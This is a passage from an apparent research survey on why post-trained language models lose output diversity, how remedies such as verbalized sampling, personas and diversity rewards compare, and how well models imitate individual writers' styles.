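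The power also applies to exact texts, not to ideas. Suppose river metaphors have a total probability of 0.5, spread evenly over ten sentences, while a thief metaphor has 0.3 and a weaver metaphor 0.2, each in a single sentence. When γ is 3, the river's share falls to about 3% and the thief's rises to 74%. Typicality bias can therefore favour an idea that people nearly always express in the same words over a more common idea that they express in many ways.

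Collecting more judgements would not remove the bias, because a larger sample only estimates the same preference more precisely. Replacing people with models might not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper adds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

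The direct remedy is to estimate the bonus for typical text and subtract it from the reward. Zhang's group instead changes the prompt, asking the model for several replies with their probabilities. The bias toward typical text cannot explain a loss of diversity during SFT, before any reward is involved, unless people or models had selected the SFT examples for their familiarity.

### One reward for people who disagree

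RLHF usually fits a single reward to everyone's judgements. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

When people disagree, the fitted reward has to combine their preferences. Given unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the reward ranks replies by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the reply to a random alternative (surveyed in Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). This favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others dislike.

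In an invented example, users ask for a holiday idea. A third most want to go climbing, a third to attend an opera festival and a third to surf. Everyone's second choice is a beach hotel, and nobody has a preference between the remaining two options. Two thirds of users prefer the hotel to any given alternative, so its reward is higher than each alternative's by log 2, about 0.69. If the four suggestions were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, training makes the hotel 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as each alternative. The model then suggests the hotel, which is nobody's first choice, 99.7% of the time.

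Borda scores also depend on which replies people compare. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of one reply can change the rewards of the others. Developers usually sample these replies from a language model, so a model that already repeats itself may distort the reward later used to train it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a separate problem that would remain even if the reward represented people's preferences perfectly. In its extreme form, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually disregards minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other, the rewards differ by only 0.04, but maximising the reward with no penalty produces the majority's choice every time. If the two replies were equally likely before RLHF, adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.02 reduces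 this to 88% of the time.

Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 51–49 split only if the earlier model was equally likely to give either reply. If it gave the majority's choice 90% of the time, the trained model still does so about 90% of the time. If it gave that reply only 10% of the time, the trained model still usually gives the minority's choice. The penalty therefore preserves the earlier model's bias towards particular replies as well as its fluency.

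In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the earlier model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled replies, whereas the reward model scored the two more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional token lowers a reply's probability. If so, the uneven probabilities do not show that the model favoured one opinion, because a long reply and a short one can express the same opinion.

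Xiao's group proposes replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which makes each reply's probability proportional to exp(R(y)). When the bonus applied to all possible texts, OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and each received some probability. A revised version applies the bonus only to replies that had a reasonably high probability under the earlier model. It brought the trained models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, as measured by a divergence the group devised. This divergence does not measure variety of ideas.

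Matching the mix of preferences in a population also does little for individual users. Suppose 70% of users want one answer and 30% want another. A model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 70% of them. A model that gives the two answers at random in a 70–30 ratio satisfies 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model can satisfy everyone only if it has information about which answer each person wants. When disagreement between people causes the narrowing, separate rewards for different people or groups are therefore a better remedy than more randomness.

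### The markers around a conversation

Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Because the same markers surround every SFT example, the model may learn to associate them with a narrow style of reply.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, including stories, everyday questions and travel recommendations. They gave each model the same instructions with and without the chat template, keeping the weights and sampling settings fixed. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance between the meanings of short stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In one demonstration, a model asked for random news wrote overwhelmingly about science with the template,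 but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

The exact markers mattered less than the conversational layout. Variety stayed low when meaningless markers replaced the originals, and it recovered only partly when the plain words "user" and "assistant" did. Raising the temperature helped less with the template than without it. Telling the model to be creative helped in some tasks, but usually not as much as removing the template.

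A model prompted without its usual template may also stop doing what the user asked, and its off-task responses would count as variety. To check this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same data with and without the template.

| Template in training | Template in use | Variety, factual questions | Variety, short stories | School mathematics | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
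| Yes | Yes | 0.499 | 0.365 | 39% | 31% |
| Yes | No | 0.667 | 0.474 | 24% | 16% |
| No | No | 0.716 | 0.398 | 44% | 31% |

Removing the template only at the time of use increased variety but made the model much worse at mathematics and at following instructions. The model trained without the template performed at least as well as the standard one and gave far more varied answers to factual questions, though such variety is not always desirable. Its short stories were only slightly more varied than the standard model's, so much of the gain in story variety from removing the template at the time of use may have come from disrupting the model.

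The template leaves traces in the weights as well. *Moir* reports an experiment in which OLMo-2-7B-Instruct generated text from an empty context.

In *Moir* (2026), the model began more than 52% of runs with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, even without a template. It had evidently learned to predict an assistant's reply by default. When runs started from a single random token instead, no first token appeared in more than 0.66% of them.

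In the author formula, the template is a strong cue for p(u|x), so this cause overlaps with the fixed assistant role. The remedy is to train with less formatting or none. Adding some unformatted text to the training data helped only slightly, as did alternating between several templates that all had the same turn-taking layout.

### Learning from a few models, and from models' own text

If the SFT examples come from one or two other models, a student model that learns the examples perfectly will inherit those models' narrowness. If this is the cause, the student should share its teachers' peculiar habits, including ones that are rare in human writing.

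Hamilton and Mimno traced one such habit, an open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues report. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of Think with Instruct, but it concerns only one pattern and does not show how much of a model's overall loss of variety comes from its teachers. The implied remedy is to use more teachers, more human examples, or a filter that removes repeated ideas as well as repeated text.

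Model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024, extends this process over several generations of models. Chance alone can cause it. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 texts. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the answer, and then no later generation can recover it from the synthetic text.

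Later work showed that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the original human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* found that errors stayed bounded when developers added synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Seddik and colleagues concluded that training only on synthetic text leads to collapse, but that a model can avoid it if the synthetic share is small enough. Keeping the human text means that rare answers never disappear completely from the training data.

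Sourati and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop that involves people. Users absorb a model's common phrases and ideas and write more like it, which changes the text that future models learn from. Keeping old human text would not fully prevent this, because the new human text would be less varied. The loop could make successive base models narrower, but it cannot explain why a single model loses variety between two checkpoints.

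### Telling the causes apart

Most of these causes can operate together, because they affect different parts of the same formula:

π\*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

Pretraining, the teachers, the template and the assistant role all shape q. Typicality bias sets α, and averaging over people who disagree distorts R_true, so it no longer reflects any one person's view of what is useful. The penalty coefficient β determines how much the typicality bias and the averaging matter. A narrow q, a small typicality bias and a weak penalty can therefore together cause severe collapse, even if none would alone.

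The causes nevertheless predict different observations:

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is important |
|---|---|
| Fixed assistant role | A different role or context restores variety with the same weights |
| Chat template | A model trained without the template is more varied and no less capable |
| Few teachers | The student copies its teachers' odd habits, and adding teachers increases variety |
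| Typicality bias | Among equally good replies, those that were likelier before training gain the most |
| Large reward gaps with a weak penalty | Narrowing increases as β falls and follows the reward |
| One reward for everyone | Replies that divide people lose to replies that nobody minds |

Typicality bias and the objective are the hardest to separate, because both act during preference optimisation. Taking logarithms of the formula suggests a test. For replies of equal quality, researchers could plot each reply's log-probability after training against its log-probability before. With no typicality bias the slope should be 1, since equal rewards preserve the original odds. A slope above 1 would indicate typicality bias, or some other pressure towards replies that were already common. Post-training strengthened the preference for the number 7, which is consistent with a slope above 1, but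 SFT may have caused part of that change.

The timing of the loss also limits how much each cause can explain. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on open-ended requests before DPO, which suggests that the SFT data and the assistant role caused that loss, rather than the reward. Typicality bias, averaging and the objective could all have contributed to Tülu 3's larger loss during DPO. *Verbalized Sampling* is therefore probably right that preference data contribute to collapse, but wrong to treat them as the fundamental cause in every model.

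## Widening output without knowing the user

Some remedies make a model's output more varied without using information about the user. Personalization should be measured against these remedies, because a system that collects personal data to increase variety should do better than one that adds variety at random. A remedy that treats everyone alike can raise only within-user diversity, but users who each ask once will still get a wider range of answers as a group.

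### Changing the sampling settings

Raising the temperature, where a provider allows it, is the simplest remedy, but it recovers little variety. Yun and colleagues found that replies stayed similar even at high temperatures. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that raising GPT-4o's temperature did not make its product ideas as varied as people's. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety because models' probabilities are poorly calibrated.

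Raising the temperature can make nonsense more likely without making sensible alternatives more likely. Suppose a model is completing "Time is like a". It gives "river" a probability of 90% and "thief" 5%, and splits the other 5% evenly among 1,000 nonsensical words. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. "River" falls to 11.5% and "thief" to 2.7%, while the nonsensical words rise to a combined 86%.

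Min-p sampling removes the nonsense by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the likeliest token's. With a fraction of 0.1, only the river and the thief remain, at 81% and 19%. The river still dominates, and a good metaphor that started at a probability of 0.005 would be discarded along with the nonsense, because the rule uses only probability and not quality.

This fits the finding by Jiang's group that most pairs of replies stayed very similar under min-p. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. It found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

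### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]", using the same 12 topics and 15 models as before. In one, they added the word "creative". In another, they told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. In the most effective one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

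The researchers measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the replies' embeddings vary. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model and from 43.7 to 120.2 when all the models' replies were pooled. The poet prompt produced the shortest replies, so longer replies do not explain the increase.

Rewording seems to make a model's most common idea less frequent, but the evidence that it adds new ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.39). The share of replies that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these replies may be original and others muddled, but the researchers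 did not measure quality.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model to write out a range of answers with their probabilities. Anyone who can type a prompt can use it:

1. Ask for five answers, each with a probability. The request can cover the full range of answers or only those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
2. Pick one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
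3. If five are not enough, ask for five more in the same conversation.

In theory, a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a stereotypical joke. When the prompt asks for a distribution of jokes, it is a set that may resemble the range the model learned in pretraining. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus (KL divergence of 0.12).

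For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from direct requests. Lower probability thresholds increased variety further. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. The method still helped when the researchers changed the temperature, top-p or min-p.

People also noticed the difference. For each type of writing, 30 people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

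| Type of writing | One text per request | Five texts per request | Five texts with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking only for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities seem to matter.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of request on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8% of the possibilities, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. But that prompt gives its instruction in the system prompt, and a plain request placed there covered only 76.3%. With both requests in the user's message, also asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% but raised Llama 8B's slightly, from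 92.4% to 93.8%. A plain list is therefore enough for short answers, but asking for probabilities is worth trying for longer writing.

The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking the model to think step by step before answering avoided this loss and improved quality in the larger models. The method also generates five texts for someone who wants one. If everyone receives similar lists and takes the first item, variety across users increases little. Deng and colleagues point out that lists of ideas from separate conversations tend to converge.

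### Giving different people different ideas

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every AI story idea came from the same prompt, which may be why the stories became more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with ideas from ten invented personas. A model built each persona from randomly chosen traits, such as cultural background, thinking style and professional interests. One was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and technology. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each persona.

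On a 100-point scale, plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 87.4 for plots by the same persona. Thirty plots from the original experiment's prompt scored 91.0. People who received the persona plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who worked alone, and there was some evidence of greater variety among writers who received a single plot.

The gap between 91.0 and 87.4 may not come from the personas, because GPT-4 wrote the original-prompt plots in separate requests, while GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as a list. The gap between 87.4 and 82.9 is better evidence because the same model wrote all of those plots in the same way. The writing experiment compared assisted writers with unassisted ones, so the conclusion that ten personas work better than one prompt depends partly on the earlier study.

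The personas were unrelated to the writers who received the ideas, so a service could get the same benefit by assigning personas at random. A personalized system has to suit its users better than random personas do.

A persona can also narrow the ideas within one conversation. Deng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. Giving the model the personas of ordinary people made separate conversations more different, but the ideas within each conversation became more alike. The researchers call this fixation, because early ideas constrain later ones.

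They reduced it by asking the model to write short titles first, revise them to differ more from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. When the model used both personas and this procedure, its ideas were more varied than people's. The researchers repeated the experiments with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reached the same conclusions.

They sorted the ideas by content because embeddings can exaggerate the human advantage. For example, two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37.

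### Using two assistants

Another option is to give each writer more than one assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some had no AI help, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both models in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The analysis covered 247 people.

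| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ideas across writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Quality compared with no AI (5-point scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |

One assistant made the ideas significantly more alike than no AI did (*p* = 0.033), while two did not (*p* = 0.950). But the direct comparison between one and two assistants was inconclusive (*p* = 0.065), so it is uncertain whether the second assistant helped. The experiment also cannot show whether any benefit came from the second model or from the separate roles. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

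### Rewarding variety and quality together

Developers can change what training rewards. A reward for variety alone is easy to exploit, because irrelevant or garbled answers are very different from each other. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, therefore rewards variety only in answers that are good enough.

During training, the model answers each request six times, with an instruction such as "You are role 1" that changes only the number. A reward model scores each answer's quality. The threshold for "good enough" comes from the scores of five answers that the original model gave to the same request:

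threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

Here α controls how strict the threshold is. An answer that reaches it also earns a reward for variety, equal to half of 1 minus its cosine similarity to the nearest of the other five answers. Because the reward uses the nearest answer, a set of five identical answers and one different one earns little. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

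The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. DivPO, the strongest rival method in the study, trains on pairs of answers in which a good, rare answer is preferred to a poor, common one. Variety is the average distance in meaning between replies to Infinity-Chat requests that were not in the training data.

| Model | Variety | Average accuracy on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|
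| Original | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done badly, so it does not show a general improvement in ability, though it does show that variety need not reduce accuracy. MoDA's accuracy figure comes from answers without role numbers. Leaving the numbers out returns the model to its standard behaviour, which is useful for questions with one correct answer.

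The trade-off is clearer with reasoning turned on. Variety rose from 0.136 to 0.909, but quality on NoveltyBench, another set of open-ended requests, fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 84%. A distance of 0.909 means an average similarity of 0.09, slightly below the figure of about 0.11 that Schaeffer's group found between replies to unrelated requests. Some of MoDA's answers may therefore have drifted off topic, although Schaeffer's group used a different embedding model.

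Both parts of the reward matter. When the researchers rewarded only variety, accuracy collapsed in the answers written with role numbers. When they rewarded only quality, the answers were less varied than the original model's answers with the same role numbers.

Training can also introduce new repetition. Asked six times for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

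*PRISM* (2026) also trains a model so that users can control variety when they sample. In mathematics and programming, it mainly aims to give later reinforcement learning a wider range of correct solutions to learn from.

Another method takes less compute because it adjusts the weights of an open model without training it. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) identified weights that were important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for ones such as "Be precise", and increased them. In a study with 720 raters, the adjusted models' suggested uses for everyday objects were 0.36 standard deviations more original and 0.43 more surprising, but less useful.

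### Matching the variety of human answers

Rewarding variety does not set a limit on it, so a model can overshoot and become over-dispersed, giving more varied answers than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both errors with a collision ratio, which is the probability that two of the model's answers match divided by the probability that two human answers match. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion.

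The table uses invented shares for three possible answers.

| Source | A | B | C | Chance that two answers match | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.54 | 1 |
| Collapsed model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.85 |
| Over-dispersed model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Model with the wrong favourite | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.54 | 1 |

The last row shows that a model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. But a model that closely matches how often people give each answer must also have about the right amount of variety because, as the paper proves, the two matching probabilities differ by at most √KL(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the human distribution and *q* is the model's.

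The researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1, the human level, on every survey. On programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, some below the human level and some above, and moved towards 1.

This remedy requires many human answers to the kinds of questions users will ask, and developers have to decide whose answers to collect. It also depends on the human answers being worth copying.

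### When human variety makes advice worse

That assumption can fail for advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared highly rated human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model sorted the replies into five approaches: constructive support, constructive challenge, practical help, comfort that enables bad choices, and harsh cynicism. Constructive support accounted for 46% of the human replies but 91% to 99.8% of the models' replies.

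The researchers then used three methods to train Olmo 3 7B Instruct to imitate human replies. By the usual measure, its replies became about as varied as people's. The effective number of approaches rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4, compared with 4.1 for people.

But 178 people with experience of giving advice preferred the original model. They ranked each imitation above it only about a quarter of the time, whether they were judging what the person asking would want now or what would help in the longer term. The imitations reproduced the flaws of human advice as well as its variety. Where a human reply had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were cynical instead.

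A two-stage method did better. First, the original model wrote advice, sometimes with guidance drawn from a human reply, and the researchers trained it on the versions whose approach was closest to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of the advice without reference to the human reply. In a second study, 159 raters ranked this model above the original 56% of the time for longer-term help and about half the time for immediate preference. They also rated it slightly more likely to cause harm (by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale), although the model judges had predicted less harm.

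Useful variety here means responding differently to different situations. Someone in a crisis may need comfort, while someone in denial may need a challenge, and choosing between them at random would serve both people badly. Counting the approaches a model uses does not show whether each one reached the right person.

### Which remedy suits which cause

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems at successive stages of Tülu 3's training. With direct requests, variety fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout, compared with 45.4% for the base model. The method avoided the loss during DPO but did not restore all the variety lost by the end of SFT. It therefore suits causes that act through preference optimisation, such as typicality bias, better than it suits narrow SFT data.

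Few studies have tested a remedy against a known cause in this way, so most of the matches below are inferences from how the remedies work.

| Cause | Most suitable remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assistant role | Varied personas or numbered roles | A persona can narrow a single conversation |
| Chat template | Training with less formatting | Only developers can do it |
| Few teachers | Fine-tuning on answers from many people | The model copies bad answers too |
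| Typicality bias | Verbalized sampling | Five texts for every one used |
| Large reward gaps with a weak penalty | A reward for variety among good answers | Quality can fall if the variety reward is too strong |
| One reward for people who disagree | Information about what each person wants | Added randomness gives many people an answer meant for someone else |

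## Prompting a model to write as a particular person

The cheapest way to tell a model whom it is writing for is to put that information in the prompt. This needs no training and no stored data, and anyone can do it with an ordinary chatbot. There are four main versions:

- a description of the person, such as their age, job, politics and personality
- a list of style traits, which a model can draw up from a sample of the person's writing
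- the writing samples themselves, with an instruction to imitate them
- a draft by the person, with an instruction to improve it but keep their voice

Wan and Kalman's invented personas added variety unrelated to the writers, so a test of personalization must also check whether the output resembles the right person.

### Testing whose variety it is

The simplest check is whether changing the persona in the prompt changes the output. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) measures this as separation, which is how much further apart replies are for different personas than for the same persona prompted repeatedly. If two replies were 0.20 apart on average for the same persona and 0.25 apart for different personas, the separation would be 0.05, and most of the variety would appear without changing the persona.

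Authorship attribution tests whether the text written for Anna sounds like Anna, which separation doesn't show. Researchers train a classifier on texts by known authors and have it predict who wrote a new text. If it attributes a model's imitation of Anna to her, the imitation has captured something that distinguishes her from the other authors. A related test, authorship verification, compares two texts and estimates whether the same person wrote both.

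A classifier can also recognise authors by their topics, so the choice of classifier matters. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, shuffled the words in each text, which removes much of the style but little of the topic. With a general-purpose embedding model, attribution accuracy fell only from 38.5% to 36%. With LUAR, an embedding model trained to recognise authors, it fell from 71% to 20.5%. LUAR is therefore the better measure of style, and three of the studies below rely on it.

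A shift that all the texts share can lower attribution accuracy, as it can with the classifiers that Sourati's group used for authors' traits. Suppose four writers have formality scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model raises each score by 2. A classifier that picks the writer with the closest original score gets only the last one right, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 25% even though the writers' scores are as far apart as before. Low attribution accuracy therefore does not prove that the authors have converged, although high accuracy is good evidence that a text has kept its author's style.

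A user's feeling that a text "sounds like me" needs to be measured separately, because people may not notice the habits a classifier relies on and may care about habits it ignores.

### Describing the person

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether models produce a realistic population when given descriptions of many different people. The researchers combined 26 attributes, from age and nationality to hobbies and medical history, into 1,144 invented people. Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each of these people, rated 131 moral scenarios and wrote self-introductions. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

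Each person's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space. Three measures compare the simulated points with the human ones:

- Coverage is the share of human neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person. A neighbourhood is a sphere around one human point, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours.
- Uniformity shows whether the points are spread out or clustered. Let U be the total distance from a set of random locations to the nearest simulated person, and W the total distance from an equal number of simulated people to their nearest neighbour. The statistic H = U/(U + W) is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
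- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around a typical point. It uses the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the distance doubles their number along a line but quadruples it on a flat surface.

The table also gives fidelity, which is the rank correlation between the trait level assigned in the description (low, neutral or high) and the resulting score. The last column gives the difference between the average scores of the high and low groups, in standard deviations.

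| Population | Coverage | H | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
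| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matched people on all three measures, a failure the researchers call persona collapse. Most of the simulated populations formed clusters and varied in far fewer directions than people do. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas were instead evenly spread and more complex than real people, but 94% of the human neighbourhoods contained none of them. Without the coverage measure, it would have looked like the best model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap for any model.

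Some of the clustering may come from the descriptions, which set each personality trait at one of only three levels. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received profiles of the 2,058 real participants, at least in a two-dimensional plot.

The five models with fidelity above 0.9 had high–low gaps of 7.7 to 13.7. Xiao and colleagues call such populations polarized and describe a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. They note that personality researchers consider a gap of 2 huge. That benchmark is too low here because it reflects differences between ordinary groups of people. A group defined as extraverted should differ much more from one defined as introverted. If a trait is normally distributed and researchers sort people into equal thirds by score, the top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. The most faithful models exaggerate well beyond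 this. But sorting people this way also gives a fidelity of about 0.94, as high as Qwen3-32B's, so a model could follow its descriptions closely without turning them into caricatures.

Exaggerated personality traits did not carry over to moral judgements, where a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in ratings. On average, the models mentioned gender in 89% of the self-introductions and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%.

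There were three self-introductions for each persona, which allows a comparison of diversity between users and within one user's outputs. Differences between personas accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation in linguistic features, depending on the model. Most of the rest was variation that one user would see by repeating the request. The models were mostly small and open-weight, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the newest assistants may do better.

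### Supplying writing samples

A sample of someone's writing contains habits that the person could not easily describe. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate 400 everyday authors. For each text, a model received a summary of the content, either alone or with five samples of the author's other writing. The table shows how often attribution classifiers ranked the imitated author among their five most likely candidates when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the proportion by which the samples narrowed the gap between the model's output without them and the author's own writing.

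| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples | Author's own text | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 62% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 23% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 33% |

Samples helped with every kind of text, but most of the gap remained for blogs and forum posts, where personal style matters most. News scored high without any samples, probably because each journalist tends to cover the same subjects and the summary reveals the subject.

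More samples did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found little difference between two samples and ten, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tried up to 20, found performance peaked at five. Selecting samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. In a follow-up with three models, it lowered attribution for emails from 69% to 36%, perhaps because similar texts show less of an author's range.

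Newer models have not clearly overcome this limit. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent styles. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked it to review a different kind of product in that person's style. They used LUAR to measure the distance between pairs of genuine reviews, which averaged 0.20 for the same author and 0.37 for different authors. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

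Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Every model except Gemini produced imitations that were, on average, further from the samples than a review by a different person would be.

Gemini's advantage came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples. By comparison, there were 58 exact repeats between one half of the reviewers' own texts and the other. Gemini still reused 690 sentences with a second prompt that prohibited copying. Copying keeps the user's wording but does not help a model say new things in the user's style.

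Zeng and Nini (2026) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, which tested GPT-4o with four kinds of prompt on emails, text messages and tweets. Some verification methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. The imitations therefore missed the target author's style and also had recognisable features of their own, including a more varied vocabulary than the human texts.

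The main obstacle doesn't seem to be a lack of information in the prompt. A classifier can identify people by their writing, often from a single text. Yet models that are given several texts by the same person reproduce only part of what makes that person's writing distinctive.

### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

Many people who use a writing assistant already have a draft. Malik and Awan measured how much rewriting erases a writer's idiolect, or individual way of using language. Their idiolect erasure rate is the accuracy of authorship attribution on the original texts minus its accuracy on the rewritten ones. They trained the attribution classifiers only on original texts, all written before generative AI.

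They told the model either to correct only grammar and spelling (light rewriting), to make the text clearer and more professional (heavy rewriting), or to improve it while keeping the author's voice. The table gives LUAR's results for heavy rewriting by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

| Kind of text | Chance | Original | Rewritten | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
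| Work emails | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News articles | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

News again appears unaffected because the topic identifies the author. A classifier that used only common function words, such as "the" and "of", became much worse at identifying the journalists, so the style of the news text had changed too. GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini Flash model caused losses of 52.5 to 60.5 points on blogs and emails, so the small model's losses were not unusual.

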